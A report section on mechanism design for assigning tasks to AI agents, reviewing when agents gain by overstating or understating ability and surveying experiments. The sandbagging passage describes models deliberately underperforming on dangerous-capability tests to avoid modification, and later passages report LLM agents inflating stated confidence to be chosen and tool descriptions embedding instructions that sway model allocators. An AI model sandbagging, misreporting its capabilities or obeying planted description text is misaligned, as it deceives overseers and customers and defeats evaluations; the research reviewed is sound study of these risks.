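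### Information about someone else's payoff

An agent's operator knows how much it values each task, and it risks getting a task it likes less if it misreports those preferences. A capability report describes what the agent is worth to the customer, so the customer bears much of the loss if the report is false.

Economists call this a case of interdependent values, meaning that one participant's information affects another's payoff. The seller of a used car, for example, knows more than the buyer about how well it runs. Azevedo and Budish's framework assumes private values instead.

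Interdependent values can make it hard even to define a stable outcome. *Two-sided matching with interdependent values* (Chakraborty, Citanna and Ostrovsky, 2010) studies colleges that have only partial information about applicants. It finds that a stable mechanism does not generally exist if colleges can see the whole matching.

An assignment can reveal information about the agents' capabilities. Suppose a customer's own test slightly favours agent K over agent L, but the customer then learns that another customer with a much better test chose L over K. The first customer may now prefer L too, so a matching that looked stable before the assignments became public may no longer be stable. An allocator could reduce this problem by collecting everyone's test results before ranking the agents, but those results would still have to be honest.

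Replacing DA with another procedure would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Hatfield and colleagues show that Boston's old school-assignment procedure never penalises a student for rising in the schools' rankings. Neither does top trading cycles, in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools. Neither procedure always produces a stable matching, so giving up stability for either wouldn't help.

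The problem extends beyond deferred acceptance. Suppose an agent might be good or bad at a task, and would rank the tasks in the same order either way. Hold everyone else's reports fixed. If one claim about its ability gets the agent an assignment it prefers, the agent should make that claim whether or not it is true. A rule under which honesty is always optimal must therefore give the agent the same assignment whichever claim it makes.

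The allocator can rely on capability reports only if more and less capable agents face different consequences for the same claim. Payments and audits can create this difference. Some of it may also arise without them, because an agent that overstates its ability is more likely to fail.

### When failure removes the incentive

Failure doesn't deter an operator that is paid by the hour or for accepting a task. If it is paid only for success, it wants the task when

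pw > c,

where p is its probability of success, w is the payment and c is the cost of an attempt. If the payment is 10 and an attempt costs 2, an agent with a 40 per cent chance of success expects a profit of 2, so it still wants the task. Only agents with less than a 20 per cent chance would stay away.

In the example with a cutoff of 0.5, payment for success deters every agent below the cutoff only if an attempt costs at least half the payment. That cost includes whatever the agent could have earned elsewhere in the same time, so the deterrent is stronger for a busy agent than for one that would otherwise be idle. It is weak when running another copy of the agent is cheap.

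Paying agents for success also makes them prefer tasks they are good at, but it doesn't determine which agent should get a task. Suppose one agent has a 60 per cent chance of completing a task and another has an 80 per cent chance. If both prefer that task to any other available, the weaker agent still has a reason to claim 90 per cent.

The same difficulty arises if an agent values success for its own sake. An agent that cares about its own successes would still want to take the task from the stronger agent. The incentive disappears only if it cares about whether the task succeeds, whoever does it. If it has both kinds of motive, let b be its private benefit from getting the task and a be the weight it puts on the task's success. An agent that displaces another at the cutoff of 0.5 gains

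b − a(0.5 − p).

With b = 1 and a = 10, agents with scores below 0.4 have no reason to exaggerate, but those between 0.4 and 0.5 still do. If b is above zero, some agents just below the cutoff will want to exaggerate, however large a is. This does little harm, because an agent that narrowly misses the cutoff does the work almost as well as the one it displaces.

Reputation can be a stronger deterrent when the same agents return to the market repeatedly. Suppose the allocator permanently excludes any agent it catches exaggerating. Honesty earns an agent h in each round, and lying earns it l until it is caught. The chance that the market continues for another round is δ, and the chance of detection in each round is d. Honesty is then at least as profitable as lying if

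h/l ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δd).

With δ = 0.99 and a 10 per cent chance of detection per round, exclusion deters an agent if honest work is worth at least about 9 per cent as much as the work it could get by lying. If the chance of detection is only 1 per cent, honest work must be worth about half as much.

But an agent that would get no work by being honest has h = 0, so the threat of exclusion doesn't deter it. In the cutoff example, this is true of every agent with a reason to lie. Exclusion works better on agents that would get a decent second choice by being honest, provided they can't return under another name.

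Detection can also be slow, because capable agents sometimes fail and weak ones sometimes succeed. Suppose the allocator accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accusing an honest agent and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a dishonest one. It needs the results of about 37 tasks to catch an agent that claims a 60 per cent success rate but succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. A smaller exaggeration may also be enough to pass the cutoff. If the agent claims 53 per cent and succeeds 48 per cent of the time, the allocator needs the results of about 600 tasks.

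With that many results, the allocator could rank the agent by its record instead of its claims. The guarantee for honest preference reports would then apply again, as it does when a college ranks applicants by exam scores. But the allocator depends most on capability claims when an agent is new or a task is unfamiliar, which is when reputation provides the least protection.

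## When does an agent gain by understating its capability or capacity?

Under agent-proposing DA, an agent that takes one task and can rank tasks freely never gains by understating its ability. The procedure respects improvements, so raising an understated claim to the honest level gets the agent the same task or a better one. Submitting a false preference list as well doesn't help, because the agent's true list does at least as well as any other under whatever rankings the understated claims produce. With the true list, honest claims do at least as well as understated ones.

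An agent that can take several tasks has no such guarantee. Suppose that, of agents H and J from the previous section, H really is the best at repairs. H then gets the repair task and J gets the design task, which H would prefer. If H understates its skill at repairs, J gets the repair task and H gets the design task.

Understating can also help a single-task agent when the tasks propose. In the first example of DA, agent A got task x instead of task y by leaving y off its list. It could have got the same result by understating its skill at y, so that y proposed to B first. B would have dropped x for y, and x would have proposed to A. In a regular and thick market, such opportunities become rare, as do opportunities to gain from false rankings.

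An agent has more reason to understate its capability or capacity when the allocator doesn't ask what it wants, doesn't let it refuse work, or gives it harder work after good results.

### When the allocator asks only about ability

Suppose an allocator collects success rates and chooses the assignment with the highest total. The true rates are:

| | Task x | Task y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.7 | 0.9 |
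| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With honest reports, the allocator gives y to A and x to B, for a total of 1.5 expected successes. The other assignment would give 1.4. Suppose A prefers x, perhaps because x takes less work for the same payment. If A reports 0.7 for y instead of 0.9, the first assignment appears to total 1.3, so the allocator gives x to A. The true expected total falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

A is better than B at both tasks, but the allocator wants A on y because its lead is 0.2 there and 0.1 on x. A can get x by claiming less than 0.8 for y, which makes its lead on y look smaller than its lead on x. It could also get x by claiming more than 0.8 for x, but its results would then tend to fall short of its claim. If it understates y, its results on x match its report, and it never does y, so the allocator has no results to compare with the false claim. To find understatements, an allocator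 would have to test agents on tasks it doesn't assign to them.

If B also prefers x, it has the same incentive. Once A reports 0.7 for y, B can win x back by reporting less than 0.6 for y. If both keep lowering their reports for y, both reach zero, and the allocator can only compare them on x. A is better at x, so it gets x and output is again 1.4.

Now suppose the allocator uses agent-proposing DA, and each task ranks the agents by their honest scores. A and B both propose to x, which holds A and rejects B, and B then proposes to y. Output is 1.4, and A no longer gains from the lie, because it gets x by reporting honestly.

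The allocator therefore gets 0.1 less output than it would by maximising the total if everyone were honest, but no less than it would get if A lied. It also still knows that A would succeed at y 90 per cent of the time, so it could try offering A more money for that task. If the allocator owns both agents and they have no reason to mislead it, maximising the total is better.

### When agents cannot refuse work

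The guarantee that proposers can't gain by misreporting assumes that an agent can leave unwanted tasks off its list. Suppose every agent must list every task. Task x has gone to a better agent, and task y pays 10 but costs agent A 12 to do. If A reports its ability honestly, it gets y and loses 2. It can avoid this loss by claiming an ability below the allocator's minimum for y, which leaves it idle.

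This doesn't contradict the theorem, because A had to submit a list other than its true one, which would have stopped before y. If A could refuse y, the task would still go undone unless another agent took it, but the allocator would learn that y pays too little instead of wrongly concluding from A's false claim that A can't do the work.

### When good results bring harder work

A worker who faces a higher target tomorrow for doing well today has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the "ratchet effect". Repeating agent-proposing DA every day doesn't create this problem by itself. Good results can't worsen a single-task agent's assignment, for any given set of reports by the others, if they only raise the agent in tomorrow's rankings and it can still rank tasks freely. The problem arises when the allocator uses good results to cut the agent's pay, take away its easier tasks or impose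 a quota of difficult ones.

How much an agent gains by holding back depends on how often the allocator reassesses it. Suppose poor results cost the agent a in the round where it produces them, and easier work is worth an extra b in each later round. Let δ be the chance that the market continues for another round. If a single entry test fixes the agent's workload permanently, underperforming on it pays when

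δb/(1 − δ) > a.

With δ = 0.9, the easier work needs to be worth only a ninth of the cost of underperforming. If the allocator instead reassesses the agent after every round, the agent must keep underperforming to keep its easier work. This pays only when

δb > a,

so the easier work must be worth at least 1.11 times the cost, which is ten times as much as before.

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) studied a related model of safety tests for AI systems. It draws on "survival bandits", problems in which a player chooses repeatedly among uncertain options and can be eliminated. The researchers proved that a rational agent's best strategy in this model includes deliberate underperformance. They also built a statistical test that uses a sequence of scores to distinguish deliberate underperformance from incompetence, and examined its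 reliability in simulations. An allocator that sees many results from the same agent faces a similar problem.

### Understating capacity

An agent with several places can sometimes gain by claiming to have fewer. Kojima and Pathak, following Sönmez's 1997 paper, illustrate this with an example of two colleges, Ash and Birch, and five students. Here the colleges are agents, and the students are tasks that propose to them. Ash has three places and ranks the tasks from 1 to 5. Birch has one place and ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Task 1 ranks Birch first, while the others rank Ash first. If all reports are honest, Ash gets tasks 2, 3 and 4.

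Suppose Ash claims to have only one place:

1. Tasks 2, 3, 4 and 5 propose to Ash, which keeps task 2 and rejects the rest.
2. The rejected tasks propose to Birch, which already holds task 1. Birch takes task 3 and rejects the others, including task 1.
3. Task 1 proposes to Ash, which takes it and rejects task 2.
4. Task 2 proposes to Birch, which keeps task 3.

Ash gets its favourite task but gives up three others. If the tasks are worth 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to Ash, its total rises from 9 to 10. If task 1 is worth only 8, its total falls to 8. Dropping only task 3 from its list, as in the earlier example, would have got Ash tasks 1, 2 and 4, which is better than both results whatever the exact values. Some list with tasks removed always does at least as well as understating capacity, so understating capacity is most useful to an agent that can't remove tasks from its list.

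An agent can gain by understating its capacity even when the agents propose. In Roth's counterexample, agent C has room for two tasks and ends up with its third and fourth choices, r and s. If it claimed room for only one, it would propose only to p, its first choice, and keep it. C gains if p is worth more to it than r and s together.

The large-market theorems also cover understated capacity, and the rough model of rejection chains shows why an agent usually loses by hiding a place. In a market of 1,000 agents where 30 per cent of proposals find a free place, the chain set off by a rejected task has about a 1 in 300 chance of returning to the agent that lied. An agent that hides one place is certain to lose a task, so to gain on average, it would need the improvement from a returning chain to be worth about 300 times as much as that task. An agent that knows the other preference lists could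 choose to hide places only when it would gain from doing so.

Kojima and Pathak note that some participants in a large market can still gain by understating capacity, but the expected gain is small if the market is also thick.

A simpler reason to hide capacity is to fill the places elsewhere. Kojima and Pathak quote a New York education official who said that a school planning to take 100 children might declare 40 places and fill the other 60 outside the process. New York was then using an unstable mechanism, which it later replaced with DA. An operator of AI agents could similarly hold back computing power for its own customers, and the large-market theorems don't cover the profit from serving them.

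In Kojima and Pathak's model, a college never gains by overstating its capacity, because it finds any group of students larger than its true capacity unacceptable. This assumption doesn't fit an operator that can accept extra tasks and finish them late without a penalty.

### How often can agents with several places gain?

In *On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, Aziz, Seedig and von Wedel (2015) measured how often colleges with several places could gain by reordering their preference lists, in markets with 100 to 200 students and 15 to 30 colleges. The colleges could not leave anyone off their lists or misstate their capacity, so the results don't show how often a college could gain by hiding places.

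They generated 1,000 sets of preferences for each type of market, with rankings that were either completely random or clustered around common orders. They then checked whether any single college could gain if it knew all the lists and everyone else reported honestly. In the table, colleges correspond to agents and students to tasks.

| | Tasks propose | Agents propose |
|---|---|---|
| Markets where at least one agent could gain, on average | 36.5% | 69.9% |
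| Range across types of market | 5.7% to 81.2% | 13.6% to 100% |
| Share of agents that could gain, within those markets | 16.6% | 9.1% |

More markets are open to manipulation when the agents propose, but fewer agents in each of those markets can gain from it. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 6 per cent of all agents could gain, whichever side proposes. Letting agents with several places propose therefore seems to provide little extra protection against manipulation.

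These figures are much higher than the one per cent or less that Roth and Peranson found among hospital programmes, but the markets are much smaller and every participant ranks the whole other side. The markets were considerably more open to manipulation when there were enough places for every student than when some students could be left out. Aziz and colleagues counted a lie as profitable only if the new group of students was better under every set of values consistent with the college's ranking. A college that would give up two average students for one excellent one has further opportunities to gain by lying, which they didn't count.

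A college that knows the other lists needs little computing to find a profitable false ranking. Aziz and colleagues showed that when colleges propose, a college with q places needs at most 2^(q−1) − 1 runs of DA to find one or establish that none exists. That is at most three runs for a college with three places and 511 for one with ten.

### Do AI models underperform on purpose?

An allocator could test agents instead of relying on their reports. This makes overstatement harder, because an agent can't easily score above its ability. But an agent can still underperform on purpose, which AI researchers call "sandbagging". They study it mainly because developers use tests to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra restrictions.

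In most experiments, the instructions either tell the model to underperform or give it a strong reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of this research, describes a study in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50 per cent of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on a general-knowledge test, then told the models to aim for particular levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions underperformed more readily. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses models trained to underperform as stand-ins for models that might do so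 strategically.

*Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model a more elaborate reason to underperform. The system prompt states that the model's goal is to help as many users as possible, that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead developers to modify it, and that it should therefore underperform covertly. A further note says that the model has already answered 10 questions correctly and that models with more than 10 correct answers will lose the capability. To exclude ordinary mistakes, the researchers counted a wrong answer as sandbagging only if another model, after reading the full transcript, judged the error deliberate.

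Developers also check whether models sandbag without being told to. *Sandbagging*, a page in a public wiki about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of 1,000 test transcripts from April 2026, 403 from the final model and 597 from a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Another model graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of underperformance. Anthropic acknowledged a residual risk of sandbagging in some of its other tests of the model. For two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging.

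This is only partly reassuring, because poor results alone don't show whether a model meant to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this point about a model that can underperform when instructed to.

None of this evidence concerns task assignment. The models had reason to underperform to stay in use or avoid modification, but none could get a task it preferred by scoring lower. Because the experiments relied heavily on instructions, they are also weak evidence that models underperform for reasons of their own. That weakness matters less in a market, where an agent's operator writes its instructions and may profit from a low score. The allocator then has to worry about whether the model will follow an instruction to underperform, and some models in these experiments did.

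## Do language-model agents misreport when the report decides the assignment?

In the experiments so far, language models mostly report honestly when honesty is their best strategy and mostly exaggerate when exaggeration benefits them. These experiments used only four to six agents in each market. They test the exact guarantee for proposers and the incentive to inflate claims, but not the large-market results for receivers.

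### Rankings under deferred acceptance

Hoshino and colleagues ran markets with five proposers and five receivers, each looking for one partner. Every proposer was a language model playing a job seeker, a student or a parent choosing a nursery. Its prompt gave it a true preference list and the goal of getting a partner as high on that list as possible. The prompt explained the matching procedure without naming it or indicating whether honesty was optimal. The model then submitted a list, which counted as truthful only if it matched the true list exactly. The researchers set the receivers' rankings in advance.

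The models were GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment used five sets of preferences and three kinds of wording under each procedure, with 100 trials per combination. Every proposer could see everyone's rankings, which made a profitable lie as easy as possible to find.

Hoshino and colleagues took three of their sets of preferences from an experiment that Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten had run with people, and reused its instructions. They compared the models with people on two of these sets, where the models ranked truthfully 95 per cent of the time under DA and people did so about 55 per cent of the time.

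The comparison also covers efficiency-adjusted DA (EADA), which first runs DA and then looks for proposals that hurt others without helping the proposer. In the earlier example of an owner with three agents, M's proposal to task u made K and L lose their favourite tasks, and M lost u anyway. EADA removes u from M's list and runs DA again, so K and L get their first choices and M still gets w. The result may be unstable, and a proposer can sometimes gain by lying.

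The table compares the models' truth-telling rates with those of people. The DA and EADA figures are for the same two sets of preferences. The human figures for the next two procedures come from other experiments with different instructions, so they are only a rough guide.

| Procedure | Is honesty always optimal for proposers? | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
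| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini, higher for GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
| Boston's old procedure | No | By far the lowest | Widespread misreporting |

People were more honest under EADA than under DA, although only DA guarantees that honesty is optimal. The models were more honest under DA, as theory predicts. Under the Boston procedure, models that lied were often matched with a better partner than they would have had if everyone had been honest.

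But the models didn't always recognise when a lie would help. Under EADA, their lies seldom helped them, even when the preferences allowed a lie that would. Gemini often submitted a false list under top trading cycles, where no lie can help, and was more honest under EADA, where one can. GPT-5.2 was more honest under top trading cycles. The rules of both procedures are complicated, and Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood them or reasoned too elaborately about strategy.

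Some of the honesty under DA may come from memorized theory. In their written reasoning, models sometimes named the procedure or mentioned its dominant strategy (the one that is best whatever others do), though the prompts contained neither. Models may also have memorized that receivers can gain by truncating their lists, so their honesty as proposers is weak evidence of how they would behave as receivers.

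The prompt's wording also affected truth-telling, which was about four percentage points lower on average when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, though the rules and preferences were the same. The drop came mainly from GPT-5.2. Matching theory does not predict this drop. An allocator assigning work would probably use language closer to the job-market version.

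The DA prompt printed in the paper's appendix includes the second stage of EADA, so the models in the DA condition may have read the wrong rules. A printing error seems more likely, because identical prompts should have produced similar truth-telling rates, but the rates under DA and EADA differed significantly in almost every condition.

A second experiment, with weaker models, supports the main finding. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B play four students applying to four schools under student-proposing DA. All four models sometimes misreported. On average, they put 4.2 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. A list of four schools contains six pairs, and a false list has at least one of them in the wrong order, so at most about a quarter of the lists can have been false.

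Briefly explaining that honesty is safe, because a rejected application moves on to the next choice, cut the error to 0.2 per cent. Prompting the models to plan through the rounds or think about what the other students would do made the rankings worse overall. Zhu and colleagues chose these models because they still made mistakes, while more capable models were already close to fully truthful.

In both experiments the models were the proposers and each took one partner, so truthful ranking was exactly optimal in a market of any size. The results show that models can usually follow a strategy-proof procedure, but neither experiment tested what a model does when honesty is only approximately optimal.

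### When stated confidence decides who is chosen

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested claims of ability instead. The six agents were two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each found material to answer a query that required searching the web, and stated how likely the material was to be relevant. The system then chose the two agents with the highest stated confidence. DA would make the same choice if there were two identical tasks and both tasks ranked the agents by stated confidence.

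The researchers fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence figure under three conditions. In the neutral condition, they simply asked again. In the selection condition, the agent received a reward of 1 if it was chosen. The third condition kept that reward and added a score for accuracy. The prompts included these payoffs. Each condition covered 200 queries, for a total of 1,200 reports.

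| Condition | Average rise in stated confidence, compared with neutral | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0% |
| Reward for selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection and accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column covers only agents whose initial confidence was too low to be chosen. In the neutral condition, models were asked again without an incentive, and their new confidence figures differed from their first ones by an average of 0.185. None of these changes took an agent over the cutoff, so random variation can't explain the crossings in the other two conditions.

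The accuracy score was 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the material was relevant and 0 if not. On its own, this score rewards honesty, because an agent that overstates its belief by d loses d² on average. But an agent that exaggerated enough to be chosen gained 1, which is at least as much as it could lose on average, since d² can't be more than 1. For example, an agent with a true belief of 0.4 that claimed 0.71 to pass a cutoff of 0.7 would lose about 0.1 in expected score and gain 1 from being chosen.

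If a higher claim would have got them chosen, the agents that stayed below the cutoff in the third condition were therefore passing up a gain. They may not have worked out that the reward for selection outweighed the penalty. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3 per cent then crossed the cutoff. For all 200 queries, the top two agents or their order differed from the honest result. The paper mainly proposes a payment rule designed to remove the incentive to misreport.

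The experiments suggest that greater skill makes models follow their incentives more closely, whether that makes them more honest or less. The more capable models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were nearly always truthful under DA, where lying can't help. Zhou and colleagues' agents exaggerated more often when they had help calculating how much they would gain from it. An allocator therefore can't assume that a model that gives honest rankings will also be honest about its abilities.

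The two experiments used different models, so directly comparing 95 per cent honesty in one with 95.8 per cent exaggeration in the other would be misleading. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. In one, the same models were much more honest under DA than under the Boston procedure, and in the other, the same models exaggerated much more with a reward for selection than without one.

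These results don't show that models exaggerate spontaneously, because the prompts either gave them a goal or stated what they stood to gain. Zhou and colleagues also assume that agents care only about the current round, so agents that care about their reputation might exaggerate less. Because the agents could not change their material, the experiment doesn't cover agents that make poor work look better than it is.

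### Allocators that respond to sales language

An agent may not need to state a false number if the allocator is a language model that reads descriptions. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe a standard for connecting agents in which each provider publishes a description of what its agent can do. They point out that a digital signature proves who published the description but not that its claims are true.

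The best evidence that such descriptions influence language models comes from experiments on tools, such as weather services, that a model can call. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two identical tools, but added to one tool's description a claim that it was the most effective for the purpose and an instruction to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78 per cent of cases and the other in 10 per cent. The ratio was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Combining several edits to the description raised usage more than elevenfold for both models.

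This advantage depends on the rival having a plain description. When one tool had the assertive sentence and the other had the combined edits, usage across ten models was almost equal, at 37 and 38 per cent. If every provider uses such language, the allocator may again choose almost at random, as it did when every agent claimed the maximum score.

An allocator could filter out the edits that were instructions to the model, but ordinary praise is harder to filter out. Haochuan Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested phrases that made no checkable claim, such as calling a tool world-class or popular with developers. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a verifiable specification helped about as much as adding a single superlative.

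Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 16 per cent of trials without praise and 51 per cent with praise. In one case, the task involved a 300-megabyte file and the praised tool could handle only 5 megabytes. Praise never had this effect when the tool covered the wrong region or language, perhaps because that kind of mismatch is easier to spot.

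Larger models may be less easily swayed by sales-heavy descriptions, but there is less evidence for this. Wang also ran an exploratory test of five models, which all favoured sales-heavy descriptions over neutral ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured them least, picking the tool with the sales-heavy description from a set of five 47 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Three other models picked it every time.

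Checking claims for accuracy would not solve this problem, because a phrase like "world-class" can't be checked but can still raise an agent in a task's ranking. Wang found that in cases with numerical limits, listing limits in separate fields and removing the sales text increased how often GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool from 49 to 88 per cent. Warning five models that some tools were commercial partners made a clear difference to only one of them.

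The order of the descriptions mattered even more than praise. When two descriptions were identical, both GPT-5.4 models chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second more often. An allocator that asks a language model to rank agents should therefore repeat the question with the agents shuffled, or the ranking may largely reflect their order in the list.

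These experiments involved tools rather than agents, and researchers wrote the descriptions. They show that a self-description can sway an allocator, but not how often agents competing for work would write misleading ones.

### The missing experiment

To test whether the large-market guarantee holds for AI agents, researchers would need to put the agents on the receiving side, where some of them can gain by truncating their lists. They would then vary the size of the market, say from 10 agents to 1,000, and compare an allocator that knows the agents' abilities with one that relies on their claims. If the market has spare agents and tasks are not too specialised, theory makes these predictions:

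| | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Allocator knows abilities, agents rank tasks | Some agents could gain from a false ranking | Almost none could |
| Allocator relies on capability claims | Many agents could gain by exaggerating | A similar share could, with less risk |

The researchers would have to count opportunities to lie profitably separately from lies. For an agent that takes one task, they could find these opportunities by rerunning DA with every truncation of its list. Suppose that 5 per cent of rankings were false in markets of every size, while the share of agents with a profitable lie fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The theorem's claim about incentives would hold, but nearly all the false rankings in the large market would be mistakes. An allocator would still have to deal with them, but removing incentives to lie wouldn't help.

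A small version of the experiment would place one language model among simulated agents that always report honestly. This matches the assumption behind Kojima and Pathak's Theorem 1 and requires only one model response per market. A second version would use language models for every agent, to test whether copies of one model misreport in the same way at the same time. With 1,000 agents and 100 trials, that would take 100,000 responses per setting, compared with 500 in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment.

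The agents would also need different information, because a prompt can easily hold ten short lists but not a thousand lists of a thousand tasks. The researchers could instead tell each agent how popular the others are and show it the results of earlier rounds, which is closer to what an operator would know. They could also give some agents a simulator for testing false lists, since Zhou and colleagues' payoff tool seems to have made exaggeration more common.

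For the capability claims, the tasks would need answers that software can check, so that the researchers could measure each agent's true success rate beforehand. Agents might state a probability in some markets and write a free description in others. Existing simulations could supply parts of the design:

- *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) has language models write product listings while seeing their rivals' listings, and measures what fraction of the claims they add are false.
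- *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) has assistant agents choose among competing businesses' agents, and tests whether persuasion and fake credentials distort the results.
- *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which models bid for work, train and build reputations. A market like this could show whether agents exaggerate less when they expect to return.

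## What happens when agents misjudge their own capabilities?

The agents that exaggerated in the previous section's experiments had something to gain. An agent can also misreport its capabilities because it doesn't know them, and no payment can make it report what it doesn't know.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separated these two causes with an experiment on work contracts. They offered each language model nine coding jobs in turn. The model gained $1 if it succeeded at a job it accepted and lost $1 if it failed. They chose jobs that the model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions to accept or decline were close to optimal given their stated probabilities of success, but every model overestimated its chances and so made poor decisions. Claude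 Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the jobs, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn about nothing. The payments already rewarded good judgement, so stronger incentives would probably not have helped.

### Equal ability, unequal confidence

Fradkin and Krishnan measured how such errors could affect task assignment. For their MarketBench benchmark, they asked six models to estimate their chance of resolving each of 93 software issues in one attempt, and compared the estimates with actual results. They then used the estimates to simulate auctions. Only one model bid in each auction, and it won the task if its bid was below a random price limit between $0 and $1.

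| Model | Average stated chance | Actual pass rate | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 passed equally often, but Gemini won about sixteen times as many auctions as GPT-5.2. The bidding formula explains why. Fradkin and Krishnan set each bid at the payment that would let the model break even if it earned the payment only on success and lost $2 on failure:

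bid = [running cost + 2(1 − p)]/p,

where p is the stated chance of success. Leaving out the running cost, Gemini's average p of 0.929 gives a bid of 15 cents, which is below 85 per cent of the possible price limits. GPT-5.2's average of 0.632 gives a bid of $1.16, which is above all of them, so GPT-5.2 could win only the tasks for which it stated a chance above two-thirds. With their true pass rate of 0.806, both would have bid 48 cents and won about half the time.

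DA would have the same problem if it ranked these models by their claims. Across the models, the standard deviation was about 2 percentage points for pass rates and about 11 for average forecast errors, so the ranking would mostly reflect confidence. The forecasts for individual tasks were not much help either, because only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than giving every task the same chance of success.

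Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a small market in which the six models did compete. Each model submitted a bid with a stated chance of success and a price. The operator gave the task to the model with the best combination of the two, and a second model took over if the first failed. The market solved 29 of 50 tasks in one run and 23 in a nominally identical run. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, whose aggressive bids won tasks that suited other models better. When a language model assigned the tasks directly, without bids, the agents solved 27. The two market runs differed by six tasks, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better.

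### Harder tasks and newer models

Most of the MarketBench models understated their ability, on tasks they usually passed. On harder tasks, models overstate it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult set of software problems. After each attempt, another agent running the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

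| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |

An allocator needs to know the chance of success before the work starts, and at that point Gemini's estimates averaged 99 per cent. A second opinion from a different model would not have been much use. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether an attempt would probably succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

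Newer models still have this problem. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal. Adding each model's average overestimate to its success rate gives its approximate average prediction:

| Model | Actual success rate | Overestimate (percentage points) | Implied prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
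| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 80% |

GLM-5.2 is far larger than the other two models, and its success rate was about 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its predicted success rate was only 6 points higher. The predictions also ranked the two small models in the wrong order. On a harder benchmark, all three lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task in that benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so their predictions would not have helped an allocator choose between them.

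*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on physical tasks in simulated homes and offices. Before starting, the models generally expected almost complete success. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, because when a correct forecast was compared with an incorrect one from the same model, the correct one had the higher confidence between 72 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The lower-tier GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 performed better than Sol and Sonnet respectively, and also judged their progress more accurately.

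Agents can misjudge one another too. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents rarely decline to use a specialist model, even when it is weaker at the task than the model they already run on. An allocator that is a language model might make the same mistake.

### Why a larger market can make this worse

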